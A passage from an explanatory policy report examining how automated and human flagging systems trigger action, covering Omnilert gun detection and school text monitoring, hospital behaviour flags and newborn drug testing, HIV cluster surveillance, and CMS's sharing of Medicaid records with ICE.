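Omnilert has apologised to the pupils but defends its design. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) quotes the company as saying it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The company also says the quick cancellation shows why human review matters. Both points are reasonable, but if the inspector general is right, the company's text messages were part of the reason the cancellation got lost. A vendor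 that uses human review to excuse its false alarms has some responsibility for whether people can see the result.

### The gun that Omnilert missed in Nashville

Omnilert most fears missing a real gun, and that had already happened. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed Josselin Corea Escalante, who was 16, wounded other pupils and died from a self-inflicted wound. Omnilert's software was running on the school's cameras but issued no alert before the shooting. The company has said the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate reading.

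Antonyous Henin, who survived the attack, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on May 1, 2026. According to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026), he accuses Omnilert of defective design, failure to warn of known limits, negligent misrepresentation and breach of Tennessee's consumer protection law, under which he seeks triple damages. He accuses the installer of placing or configuring the cameras badly. The failure-to-warn claim may matter most to other schools, because even if the software worked as designed, Omnilert could lose on that claim if it did not tell the buyer how much the results depend on distance, lighting and whether the weapon is visible.

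The company's advertising is central to the case. The company had promised detection "before a shot is fired" and "unparalleled reliability". After the shooting, it reportedly removed the references to reliability and added a warning about false alerts. Henin's lawyers treat the change as an admission, but a jury may never hear about it. Courts generally exclude evidence of later improvements as proof of fault, so that companies are not afraid to make them.

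A district can move cameras closer to entrances and make cancellations binding without choosing between the pupils in the two lawsuits. Henin may seem to want a more sensitive detector and the Kenwood pupils a less sensitive one, but changing the threshold is not the only remedy. A lower threshold would have helped little at Antioch if the cameras had no clear view of the gun. At Kenwood, the boys could have been protected without a higher threshold, because reviewers had corrected the error before the harm began.

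Neither case shows how many guns the software finds. Baltimore County's officials told a county councillor about occasions when Omnilert's information had helped prevent bad outcomes, and fewer than 1% of several thousand alerts could still be dozens of serious events. But no one knows how many guns entered the schools without an alert. The nearest substitute for that count is a staged test in which staff warn the police and the monitors, then carry replica weapons past each camera at different distances and times of day.

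### Software that reads what pupils type

Programs such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Lightspeed follow the same steps with text. Gaggle mainly scans email, documents and chats in school-run accounts, while GoGuardian and Lightspeed also check searches and web pages on school devices. All three look for language related to suicide, self-harm, violence or bullying, and some also look for sexual material. Depending on the product and the contract, the vendor's reviewers may read flagged text before it goes to a school contact, and urgent alerts may lead to a phone call at night.

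Alerts from scanned school accounts are harder for a person to check than alerts from weapon cameras. Three officials took two minutes to see that Allen was not holding a weapon, but whether a sentence signals danger depends on who wrote it, to whom, and whether it is a joke, a song lyric or an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. A reviewer at the vendor knows almost none of this. A school counsellor may know all of it, but is probably asleep when an alert arrives at midnight.

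Records that the Associated Press obtained from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, show that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nothing of concern. Over 200 came from homework. Gaggle's rate of useful alerts was far better than Omnilert's, but the officials knew that the software had flagged each incident they judged, and nobody searched the unflagged messages for what Gaggle had missed.

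What happens after review depends on local rules, which can lead to harsh outcomes even when reviewers are careful. The Associated Press also described a Tennessee case in which a 13-year-old girl made an offensive joke about killing people in a chat on her school account. The software flagged it, and police arrested her the same day and held her overnight. State law requires schools to report threats of mass violence, so staff who recognised the joke had little room to treat it as one.

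Fortune (2025) reports a gentler but still coercive response in Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 pupils. The school safety programme there received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years. They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts, under the Baker Act, a state law that allows the authorities to require a mental health evaluation of someone who may be a danger to themselves or others.

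If most of those 72 children were in real danger, Gaggle found 18 a year whom adults might otherwise have missed, and few parents would give that up. But the hospitalisations do not show that the alerts were right, because the alerts helped to cause them. An officer who arrives with a printout of a child's message about dying has a strong reason to act on it. It would be useful to know how many of the children the clinicians kept in hospital, how many already had a counsellor, and how they were a year later. Fortune also quotes the objection that many children remember an involuntary examination as harmful. Amy Bennett, chief of staff at Lightspeed, argues that such software lets understaffed schools be "proactive rather than punitive". Whether that is true depends almost entirely on what help the school can offer after an alert.

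### Why some pupils are scanned more, and what it costs them

School software scans more of a pupil's messages if the pupil's only computer belongs to the school, as was the case for many at the New Jersey high school that the ACLU described, than if the pupil can write to friends from their own laptop and private email account. The extra scanning produces more false alarms even if the software treats every message identically. If it wrongly flags one harmless message in 20,000, a pupil who sends 1,000 messages a year through the school's systems has a 5% chance of at least one false alert, and a pupil who sends 6,000 has a 26% chance. A test that compared error rates per message would not show this difference.

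Some disabled pupils are probably exposed in the same way. A pupil who cannot write by hand, or who speaks through a device, may produce nearly all schoolwork and much conversation on equipment the school manages. There is no good count of how many alerts this causes. A district that wants one should compare alerts per pupil, and not only alerts per message, for pupils with and without disability plans.

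For gay and transgender pupils, the main danger is that an alert can reveal their sexuality or gender identity. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 29% of LGBTQ pupils at schools with monitoring said the software had led to them or another pupil they knew being outed. This is not the rate at which pupils are outed, because one outing in a school with 40 LGBTQ pupils could produce 40 positive answers. It is still good evidence that these pupils know it happens, and that knowledge alone can stop a pupil from writing to a counsellor.

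A correct alert can still lead a school to out a pupil. Suppose a pupil writes to a friend that she wants to die because her parents would reject her if she came out. If the school sends her parents a copy of the message, it outs her to them. The school can avoid this by telling the family that it is worried about her safety and keeping the message itself with the counsellor, unless a clinician decides otherwise.

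The evidence on Black pupils is less direct. Sap, Card and colleagues found in 2019 that systems for detecting offensive language were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by other people. These were research models applied to tweets, so the finding is a reason to test school products but does not show how those products perform. The response to a flag may matter as much as the flag itself. In the same 2022 survey, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring reported that police had contacted at least one pupil because of it. A pupil from a group that already has more contact with the police has more to lose from each visit.

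### Whether alerts prevent suicide or violence

The most careful review of AI-based monitoring for suicide risk came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 2023. Ayer, Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed school staff, health workers and others and looked for evidence that the monitoring works. Some staff described pupils at risk whom they would not otherwise have found, but the researchers found hardly any data on accuracy or on whether pupils were better off after an alert. The testimony makes it likely that the software sometimes helps, but we can't tell from it how often, or how many pupils stopped confiding in anyone because they knew the software was there.

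Any one district would struggle to produce better data because suicide is rare. A district of 100,000 pupils that averaged five suicides a year would expect 20 over four years, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 12 to 29. The software would have to prevent about half of all suicides for the effect to show in the district's own figures. Neither a vendor nor a critic can therefore show much by pointing to a change in one district's deaths. A convincing study would need to cover many districts that adopted the software at different times and measure more common outcomes, such as emergency visits for self-harm.

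The case that scanning prevents violence is even weaker, because school attacks are rarer than suicides and most people who write threats never carry them out. Some attackers do announce their plans, though, and a school would struggle to justify ignoring such a message. This is the best argument for keeping a narrow search for explicit threats, but it does not support searching for swear words, sexuality or general unhappiness.

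Courts have yet to settle how far schools may go in monitoring pupils. Current and former pupils in Lawrence sued their district in federal court in August 2025, arguing that scanning everything they wrote was an unreasonable search and a restraint on their speech. American schools may generally search a pupil on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than police must meet, but the software reads every account without any prior suspicion. The district can reply that it owns the accounts and tells pupils so, though this is less persuasive where a pupil has no other computer.

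### What a school has to choose

The alert threshold should differ between weapon cameras and scanned school accounts. A low threshold is defensible for guns because a reviewer can discard a false alarm in seconds and the person in the picture need never know. Reviewing a message is itself an intrusion, because an adult has read a child's private writing even if the alert goes no further. A school should therefore scan messages for fewer things and accept that it will miss some.

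The Lawyers' Committee recommends that nobody override the cancellation of an alert unless the designated reviewers agree. If the reviewers are wrong, people could die because of a minute's delay, so the rule needs an exception for anyone who sees a gun in person, who should call the police at once. Someone who has only seen the software's image should call the reviewers. Alerts about messages should go to a reviewer who knows the pupil, which in most schools means a counsellor and not the police officer on site.

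Pupils in crisis often write at night, which is the best argument for monitoring at all hours. But a school with nobody on duty at night in practice sends its alerts to the police. It should either pay for a crisis counsellor who can phone the family or limit the software to school hours. If it keeps the night alerts, it should restrict them to immediate danger and tell pupils and parents who will respond to them.

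Stored alerts can leak. When reporters from the Seattle Times and the Associated Press asked the schools in Vancouver, Washington, for records about their monitoring software, the district accidentally gave them access to nearly 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, some of them about depression and suicide. Deleting false alerts quickly would limit such leaks, but it would destroy the evidence needed for an audit. A sensible compromise is to delete the text or image after a school term and keep only the date, the type of alert, the reviewer's decision, and the pupil's group if the school records it. If somebody has complained, the school should keep everything until the complaint is closed.

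The rule for contacting police needs to be the most precise. The school should write down which alerts lead to a call, who makes it, and what that person must say, including that the report comes from software and whether anyone has confirmed it. The Lawyers' Committee also wants cancellations to appear automatically in the dispatch system and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. Baltimore County could test this with a drill. Staff would raise a mock alert one evening, cancel it, and have someone phone the precinct with the screenshot, to see whether the dispatcher asks about the alert's status before assigning a car.

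## Deciding when a medical record should set off a flag or a report

A warning in a medical record may stay with a patient for years, whereas a school can close a false weapon alert in minutes. An electronic health record is the shared file in which doctors, nurses and laboratories enter what they learn about a patient. A clinician can decide case by case whether an entry calls for action, a fixed rule can require action, or a score that adds up several answers can trigger it above a threshold. Everyone who opens the file sees a flag, but a report goes to a government agency outside the hospital, which may pass it on.

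### Behaviour flags

Staff attach a behaviour flag to a patient's record after a threat or an assault, to warn colleagues at the next visit. About three quarters of emergency nurses and a quarter of emergency doctors have been physically assaulted at work, according to Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues (2023) in *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record*. At the three Philadelphia emergency departments they studied, any nurse, technician or doctor could place a flag.

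Among 195,601 patients who visited between 2017 and 2019, 683 had a flag. The rate was 4.0 per 1,000 for Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 for white patients, a ratio of about 1.7. After adjustment for age, sex, time of visit and other factors, the ratio was 2.52, probably higher because the model counted visits rather than patients. Flagged Black patients made about twelve visits each and flagged white patients about six, so staff saw the warning more often with Black patients. Flagged Black patients also waited longer than flagged white patients, a median of 28 minutes against 18, but the flag may not have caused this, since Black patients without flags may wait longer too.

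These figures are now historical, and a larger weakness is that Agarwal and colleagues had no data on what each patient had done. They could not tell whether patients behaved differently or staff tolerated their behavior differently. Some flags may reflect severe pain that staff mistook for aggression. Of 500 patients who came in with complaints related to sickle cell disease, which mostly affects Black people in the United States, 45 had a flag.

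Foltz, Badolato and colleagues (2025) made a more like-for-like comparison in *Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*. They studied 5,121 mental-health visits to a children's emergency department, where social workers filled in a form about past violence, threats and impulsiveness. The form produced no score, so the social worker chose a low, moderate or high risk flag. Staff used the form equally often for all groups, but rated 19.8% of Black children high risk, compared with 9.8% of white children. After adjustment, the odds of a high-risk rating were 1.71 times as high for Black children as for white children, and much lower for Hispanic children than for white children.

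The paper's main finding is that Black children had four times the odds of a high-risk flag compared with white children who gave similar answers. That figure is uncertain because it comes from 299 children with a history of violence and no other aggressive behaviour on the form, and only three of the 28 white children among them had the flag. The plausible range is 1.16 to 13.69, without adjustment for age or sex. A high-risk flag also reappeared at every later emergency visit, even if a social worker had since rated the child low risk.

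Some flags describe somebody other than the patient. Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, examined 55,865 hospital stays by children in San Francisco between 2012 and 2021. Staff placed 236 flags, 88 of them on babies under one. The adjusted rate of flags was 2.07 times as high for Black children as for white children, and the ratio for infants was 1.96. Babies are too young to threaten staff, so their flags must concern the parents or the family's situation. A third of all the flags recorded a hold by child protective services. A warning about an adult then stays in the child's file for later visits.

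Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a team should approve each flag. The San Francisco hospitals already had such a team, a safety office that decided whether to place a flag when staff referred concerns to it. But the hospitals had no guidelines on what justified a flag or when to remove it, and team approval without such criteria evidently does not prevent unequal rates.

| Who or what decides | What speaks for it | How it fails | Where the failure shows |
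|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician on shift | Knows what happened and can allow for pain or confusion | Staff judge similar conduct differently | Flags per recorded incident differ between groups |
| A fixed rule, such as a flag for any assault | The same act brings the same flag | A delirious patient counts as an attacker, and a credible threat may not count | Flags cluster among patients with dementia or psychosis |
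| A score from standard questions | The same answers bring the same result | The answers may already be biased | High scorers in one group turn violent less often |

A score would have kept social workers from using their discretion to treat children with the same answers differently, but it would not have corrected the answers, some of which came from police who had brought the child in. Foltz and colleagues cite research finding that police bring in Black children for agitation more often than white children.

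It is also unclear how much flags improve safety. Edwell and colleagues cite a systematic Cochrane review, which concluded that most such interventions do not reliably reduce violence. In *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags*, most of the nurses interviewed called flags unhelpful, though more than half said a flag made them approach the patient with caution. Some had treated a flagged patient differently in ways they regretted, or had seen others do so.

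The best arrangement is probably a fixed minimum standard for flagging plus review by a second reader. The flag should record what happened, when, and whether the patient or a relative did it. It should expire after a year unless someone renews it, a limit that Agarwal and colleagues also propose. To test for bias, a hospital could remove names and race from 100 incident reports and ask a fresh reader which ones deserved a flag. The sample must include incidents that led to no flag, or the test will miss white patients whom staff excused.

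### How a drug test at birth becomes a report

Federal law requires hospitals to notify child-welfare agencies when a baby is born "affected by" substances. Neither federal law nor the law in most states requires a drug test, but hospitals often test because they fear missing a baby at risk, according to the nonprofit newsroom The Marshall Project (2025). A clinician orders a test of the mother's urine, or of the baby's first stool or umbilical cord, which can reveal drug use over the later months of pregnancy. A positive result may go to a social worker, then to a child-protection agency and sometimes to the police. Missouri hospitals must report every positive result at delivery for an illegal or non-prescribed drug, including cannabis.

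Castellano (2026), in *Tens of Thousands of Mothers Were Flagged to Police*, counted more than 70,000 cases that reached law enforcement, and calls that figure a significant undercount. Straight Arrow News' *Black mothers more likely to be flagged to police* summarises a related investigation of child-welfare data, which found that agencies in eight states referred Black families to police more often than white families, and in Minnesota 3.6 times as often. More than half of the referrals came after the agency had cleared the parents or found no evidence of imminent danger.

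A positive drug test can mislead in two ways. Urine tests may react to poppy seeds or blood pressure medicine, and The Marshall Project reports false positive rates as high as 50%. A test can also correctly detect a drug that the hospital supplied, such as the fentanyl in an epidural. The Marshall Project's *Hospitals Gave Patients Meds During Childbirth, Then Reported Them* (2024) describes mothers whom hospitals reported for this reason. At a St Louis hospital that used a precise laboratory method, prescribed drugs accounted for 113 of 220 positive results for substances other than cannabis, according to figures in *Racial Equity in Urine Drug Screening Policies in Labor and Delivery* (Azimi, Trammel and colleagues, 2025). Checking the patient's medication list before any report would catch these cases.

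Testing can get the mother into treatment and protect the child. *Newborn had cocaine in her system. Richmond CPS screened out the report* (Hipolit, 2026) describes a baby in Virginia who died of cocaine toxicity a month after birth. The hospital had found cocaine in her urine and reported it, but the child-protection agency closed the report at the first stage. Her death shows that missing a danger can be fatal, but it is weaker evidence for testing more mothers, because the test and the report both worked and the agency failed to act. An agency that receives thousands of reports about cannabis or epidurals may also find it harder to pick out the urgent one.

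### Who gets tested, and who tests positive

In *Racial disparities in drug toxicology testing among pregnant women & infants*, Choi, Knopf and colleagues (2026) pooled six studies of more than 50,000 mothers and infants and found that hospitals tested Black women and their babies for drugs 2.58 times as often as white women and their babies. All six studies appeared before 2023, so the figure describes earlier practice.

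A higher testing rate in one group does not by itself prove bias, because that group may more often have medical reasons for a test. Dreyer, McGuire and colleagues, in *Racial Disparities in Infant Drug Testing*, looked for such reasons in the records of 140,562 babies born in Indiana from 2019 to 2023. Hospitals tested 16.5% of Black babies and 7.3% of white babies. Differences in recorded risks, such as a mother's history of substance use disorder, explained about 38% of the gap. The rest may come from bias or from warning signs that clinicians saw but did not record.

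About 20% of the tests were positive among both Black and white babies, but Dreyer and colleagues rightly treat the equal rates as inconclusive. One would expect fewer positives among Black babies if clinicians tested them on weaker suspicion, but averages can hide a double standard. Suppose that clinicians test white babies only if they have a 20% risk of exposure, while half of the Black babies they test have a 35% risk and half have a 5% risk. Both groups would average 20% positive, even though clinicians would be testing Black babies at a 5% risk and ignoring the same risk in white babies.

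In *Association of Race With Urine Toxicology Testing Among Pregnant Patients*, Jarlenski, Shroff and colleagues (2023) studied 37,860 births between 2018 and 2021 in a Pennsylvania health system with a written testing policy. Among patients with a recorded history of substance use, staff tested 76% of Black patients and 69% of white patients, after adjustment, but Black patients had a lower predicted chance of a positive result (58%, against 67% for white patients). The policy also required a test for patients who had few prenatal visits. That rule covered 11,115 patients, but staff tested only 4,636 patients for any reason. Staff therefore applied the rule to fewer than half of the patients it covered, so in practice testing depended on clinical judgement, which an auditor could not learn from the policy alone.

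The inequality seems to arise mostly when someone orders the test. *Disparities in Maternal-Infant Drug Testing, Social Work Assessment, and Custody*, a study of five hospitals, found unequal testing but no link between race and child-protection involvement among the families tested. Even if families are treated equally after the test, unequal testing still leads to unequal reporting. If Indiana's hospitals reported every positive result and nothing else, they would report 3.3% of Black families and 1.4% of white ones. Testing white babies less often can also do harm, since some of those not tested will have been exposed to opioids and gone home without treatment.

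### What a standard rule changed

In October 2022 the St Louis hospital stopped accepting cannabis use alone or limited prenatal care as a reason to drug-test mothers. Both criteria had led staff to test Black patients more often, and the tests seldom found other drugs. The hospital also changed its ordering software so that clinicians had to select an approved reason before requesting a test. Azimi and colleagues compared the 16 months before these changes with the 16 months after, among 8,582 Black and white patients.

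| Share of patients | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 23.2% | 11.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Reported to child protection | 11.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| Found to have used a non-prescribed drug other than cannabis | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| The same finding, as a share of those tested | 9.7% | 25.0% | 45.3% | 57.0% |

The gaps in tests and reports nearly closed, but a gap remained in the positive predictive value of the decision to test (last row). A single list of approved reasons limits who can be tested, but the reasons can still vary in strength. "History of substance use" may mean last month or ten years ago, and staff may ask one group about it more closely. Azimi and colleagues report the remaining 12-point difference as highly significant, but on their own counts (43 of 95 patients against 45 of 79), a difference that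 large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

The rule does not seem to have harmed babies. Diagnoses of drug withdrawal in newborns stayed at about 2%, and admissions to intensive care did not rise. The hospital found 88 patients using non-prescribed drugs other than cannabis, down from 107, a difference that could be due to chance. But the numbers are too small to rule out that the hospital missed a sizeable number of real cases. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in those years may have contributed to the results.

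Reports fell by about half while tests fell by three quarters. After the change the hospital made 165 reports but had only 131 positive tests from mothers, so at least 34 reports must have begun some other way. Some may have begun with a test of the newborn, which a rule for testing mothers can miss. *The impact of an obstetric substance use screening and biologic testing protocol* (Baffoe-Bonnie, Bethell and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Duke University standardised the testing of mothers in 2021, the share of newborns tested fell from 6.2% to 4.5%. But the number of newborns tested without a matching test of the mother rose from 63 to 109, according to *Maternal and Neonatal Substance Screening Discordance* (Baffoe-Bonnie, Lunn and colleagues, 2025). Clinicians caring for the babies could still decide whether to test them, and the protocol required the mother's consent only for her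 own test. Black newborns still had higher odds of a test, though the difference shrank after adjustment for insurance.

Other hospitals have used a questionnaire to decide whom to test. At Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, patients answer questions on a tablet and an algorithm determines who needs a urine drug test. Naqvi, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Substance Use Screening Program on Racial Disparities in Urine Toxicology Testing*, found that Black patients' share of tests fell from 27% to 6%, in line with their share of admissions. That is encouraging, but the hospital tested only 32 patients after the change, so 6% is two people. Patients with public insurance still made up 53% of those tested. A hospital that checked only for differences by race would not notice if poorer patients still received most of the tests.

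A screening questionnaire misses substance use when patients don't trust it enough to disclose. *Evaluating a Multi-pronged Initiative to Decrease Racial and Ethnic Inequities* (Besculides, Klepser and colleagues, 2025) reports that two Mount Sinai hospitals in New York screened 99% of 21,342 patients with the same questions, and 0.45% screened positive. In a national survey, the rate of substance use in pregnancy was 5.1%. The populations may differ, but the most likely explanation is that patients did not disclose their use. Some told the researchers they feared being judged, forced into treatment or reported. The hospitals made almost no child-protection referrals for drug use alone, which removed much of the harm, but they may also have offered treatment to few of the women who needed it.

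Testing everyone would remove the choice of whom to test, but it would also lead to more errors. In a hospital with 5,000 births a year where 5% of mothers use drugs, a test that wrongly flags 1% of the other mothers would produce nearly 50 false positives annually. *How Can Newborn Toxicology Testing Be More Equitable?* notes that professional bodies advise against universal testing of pregnant patients because bias can still affect care and reports to child protection.

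Hospitals should have separate rules for drug testing and reporting. Staff should test when the result would change treatment, using the same criteria for mother and baby, and a second person should check the medication list before a report leaves the hospital. Where state law makes reporting automatic, as in Missouri, the hospital can't use judgement after it decides to test. Each quarter, the hospital should count tests, positives and reports by race and insurance, and separately count newborns tested without their mothers.

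### HIV clusters

HIV's genes change quickly as the virus spreads, so two people with nearly identical viruses probably belong to the same recent chain of infections. Health departments in the United States use this to find outbreaks. When a doctor orders a routine test to learn which drugs a patient's virus resists, the laboratory reads part of the virus's genetic sequence. The result goes to the health department, which groups highly similar sequences into clusters. Nobody asks the patient for specific consent, according to *Impact of Disclosing to Patients the Use of Antiretroviral Resistance Testing Results*. Since 2018 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has required the health departments it funds to look for these clusters.

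If five people in five counties are diagnosed with HIV in one year, no county may notice a rise, but the genetic sequences of their viruses can reveal a single outbreak. Staff can then offer treatment, testing and preventive medicine to the people most likely to need them. Fast-growing clusters cause a disproportionate share of new infections, and the CDC says the method has helped to detect hundreds of them, according to *Prioritization of ethical concerns regarding HIV molecular epidemiology*. But detecting a cluster does not necessarily prevent infections, and *More evidence is needed to improve molecular HIV surveillance* calls for better proof of benefit.

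The main objection is that the data could be used for purposes other than the one they were collected for. Many advocates fear that police or prosecutors could obtain them, and some states make it a crime to expose another person to HIV or to conceal an infection from a partner. *Health policy counterpublics* reports that networks of people living with HIV warned in 2021 that genetic surveillance and these laws could combine into "a perfect storm". HIV affects gay men and Black Americans far more than most other groups, so they would bear most of that risk.

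Similar viruses do not prove that one person infected another, because a third person may have infected both. A prosecutor could still use a cluster of similar viruses as a lead and look for other evidence. *What Should Health Departments Do with HIV Sequence Data?* argues that the risks resemble those of reporting HIV cases by name, which all states already do. The comparison is fair as far as identity goes, but a list of names does not show whose infections may be connected, which is what an investigator would want to know.

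Health departments face the same choice of trigger as hospitals. Investigators who rely on judgement can notice a local rise in diagnoses and understand its context, but they may miss an outbreak spread over several counties. A fixed threshold for genetic similarity and growth treats all sequences alike, but it can only find people who have had a resistance test. It misses those without regular care, so a cluster may be larger than it appears. A score that ranks clusters by expected growth helps a short-staffed department decide whom to contact first, but it may repeatedly send staff to the communities with the most testing.

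Asking each patient's permission would respect their wishes, but refusals could hide parts of an outbreak. The stronger protection is a law that bars police and prosecutors from accessing the sequences and cluster lists, together with a plain explanation to patients before the test. Health departments can measure the benefit of this surveillance by comparing new infections in clusters they reached early with those in similar clusters they reached late. They can measure the harm by counting how many people refuse resistance tests or stop treatment after a call from the department.

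## Limiting what is disclosed: Medicaid records and immigration enforcement

A law barring police access would protect HIV sequences best, but some laws require disclosure. An agency that must disclose records can still limit which people and facts they include. The best-documented example is Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, whose records federal officials began giving to ICE in 2025. Court orders, emails and sworn statements from the resulting lawsuit cover every step of a disclosure: who requests the records and on what authority, which people and fields the request covers, how the sender separates permitted records from the rest, and how everyone deletes their copies.

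### Why people without lawful status appear in Medicaid records

The federal government and the states run Medicaid together. State agencies send enrolment details and claims for treatment to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). CMS keeps them in a national database, T-MSIS, which holds records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

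People without lawful status cannot enrol in ordinary Medicaid, but it can pay for their emergency treatment, such as care for a broken pelvis, if they meet the programme's other conditions, such as having a low income. Hospitals have good reason to claim, because they may otherwise bear the cost, and each claim puts the patient's details into the state's files and then into T-MSIS. MyAttorneyUSA's *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026) cites a medical journal study that found emergency care of this kind accounts for less than 1% of Medicaid spending.

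A citizen's enrolment can also reveal where a relative lives. The health-policy research group KFF explains in *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) that states may not demand the immigration status of household members who aren't applying. When a citizen child enrols, the family's address enters the database even if the parents' immigration status does not. Some states also use their own money to cover residents without lawful status. These states do not have to send those records to CMS, so they can protect these patients by removing their records from the files before each transfer.

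### A promise and its reversal

For years CMS promised on its websites to use personal information only to run its health programmes. It told immigrant families that it would not use their immigration status for enforcement, and ICE had a matching policy from 2013. But in June 2025 CMS gave Medicaid data to immigration officials. KFF cites reports that the transfer covered millions of noncitizens in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia.

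A formal agreement followed in July, giving selected ICE employees direct access to T-MSIS for renewable two-month periods. The data included names, addresses, Social Security numbers, race and ethnicity. The agreement also mentioned bank details and internet addresses, and it did not limit searches to noncitizens. The two-month limit was sensible, but it could not stop an employee from copying addresses while they had access.

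A group of states led by California sued. On August 12, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He found nothing categorically unlawful about ICE obtaining data from a health agency, but he objected to the way the agencies had changed their policy. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside arbitrary agency decisions, and he saw no sign that the agencies had weighed the harm to Medicaid or the trust that patients, hospitals and states had placed in the old promise. The agencies also apparently had not considered a narrower option, such as giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally.

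Chhabria barred ICE from using the plaintiff states' data for immigration enforcement until the agencies had made a reasoned decision. His order covered 20 states, and Kentucky and Wisconsin joined them in September.

### The government's case

ICE withdrew its 2013 policy in October, and CMS explained its reasons in the Federal Register's *Notice of Medicaid Information Sharing* (2025). CMS relies mainly on 8 U.S.C. § 1360(b), a 1952 law that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, any information in their records about the "identity and location of aliens". Congress restricted Medicaid for many immigrants in 1996 but kept payment for emergencies. CMS argues that Congress therefore created both this emergency benefit and the government's access to the records it generates.

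ICE's practical argument is that Medicaid data are accurate and would improve its own. This deserves weight, because an officer with an old address may go to a stranger's home. But the addresses are accurate partly because patients had no reason to hide them, as was true of the census answers that the army used in 1942. Once patients know that ICE may see their addresses, some will stay away or give a cousin's address, and the data will become less useful both to ICE and to hospitals arranging follow-up appointments.

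CMS also gave "little to no weight" to the trust people had placed in its promises. Noncitizens generally have a legal duty to tell immigration authorities where they live, so CMS reasoned that they could not reasonably expect Medicaid to keep their addresses secret. That is a fair point about the roofer's legal rights, but it is much weaker for the roofer's citizen children, who have no such duty. It also does not explain why CMS published a specific assurance that it now gives so little weight.

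In public, a DHS spokeswoman gave a different reason, saying in CBS News' *ICE can access some Medicaid information for deportation efforts after court ruling* that the policy would keep people in the country illegally from receiving benefits meant for others. To check eligibility, an agency needs to know a patient's immigration status but does not need to send the patient's address to ICE. The legal argument for disclosure is stronger because it is openly about finding people.

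### Six fields, and only some people

In its second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on December 29, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted much of the government's case. Judge Chhabria held that the statutes clearly authorise ICE to get basic information about people unlawfully present, and that general privacy laws do not prevent it. He considered the agencies' explanation "hardly" a masterpiece, but good enough given the deference the court owed them.

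He nevertheless limited the data that CMS may give ICE from the 22 plaintiff states. The data must come from the Medicaid programme and concern people who are not lawfully residing in the United States. They may cover only six fields: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. CMS may not share permitted information that it cannot separate from protected information, such as a citizen's address or a health record.

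The list does not include names. This would not matter if ICE asked about people it could already name, but without names, addresses and birth dates would be much less useful for finding anyone else.

Chhabria refused to allow wider disclosure because the agencies could not explain what they wanted. ICE had reserved the right to request other data case by case, and its October memo asserted that it could use health-agency data for "any and all law enforcement activities" within its powers, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE releases policy memo on expanded use of HHS data* (2025). At a hearing, the government said the policy covered only people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but its later brief said that ICE might obtain citizens' data. It was also unclear whether medical records were covered.

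These limits are temporary and apply only to the states that sued. They last until the lawsuit ends or until 14 days after the agencies issue a new policy explaining what more they need and why, whichever comes first. Chhabria had noted in August that the states could presumably have asked him to suspend the policy everywhere, but they sought protection only for their own data. The limits therefore don't protect patients in states such as Texas and Florida.

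### Why the database could not produce the file

The order depends on a distinction that T-MSIS may not record. KFF examined the version that researchers use, which places each enrollee in one of four immigration categories.

| Category in T-MSIS | Who is in it | Could CMS send these records under the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen or national | US citizens and nationals | No |
| Qualified noncitizen | Permanent residents and certain others with lawful status | No |
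| Lawfully present under a children's health law | Pregnant people and children, in states that chose to cover them | No |
| Emergency care only | People without lawful status, permanent residents still in a five-year waiting period, and other lawful immigrants | Only some, and the category does not show which |

Suppose that 6,000 of a state's 10,000 emergency-only patients have no lawful status. A file of all 10,000 would wrongly include 4,000 people, so its positive predictive value would be 60%. Under the order, CMS could not send any of these records just because the patients are in the emergency-only group. The problem will grow as more lawful immigrants fall into that group from October 2026, when a 2025 law restricts Medicaid for refugees, people granted asylum and some others.

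Records also go out of date. A patient who was undocumented during a hospital visit may have gained lawful status since, and the researchers' data are generally almost two years old. CMS probably has newer data, and perhaps extra fields. But Dan Greenberg of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Fox News (2026) that the database seemed to offer no simple way to single out undocumented people. He suspected that officials, unable to isolate the relevant records, might have handed over "the whole filing cabinet".

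### What happened to the January file

The earlier injunction expired on January 5, 2026, and two days later CMS sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, some of them lawfully in the country. The problems that followed became public over the next six months, largely through the lawsuit and NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026).

| When | What happened | Step that failed |
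|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | CMS gives ICE data, then direct access to the database | Authority: a statute existed, but the agencies had not justified dropping their promise |
| January 2026 | CMS sends a file on refugees in Minnesota that includes US citizens | About whom: refugees are lawfully present |
| January 7, 2026 | CMS sends the file on millions | Separation: CMS included people lawfully in the country |
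| After January 7 | ICE passes that file to its contractor Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat | Onward sharing: the file left ICE through a chat |
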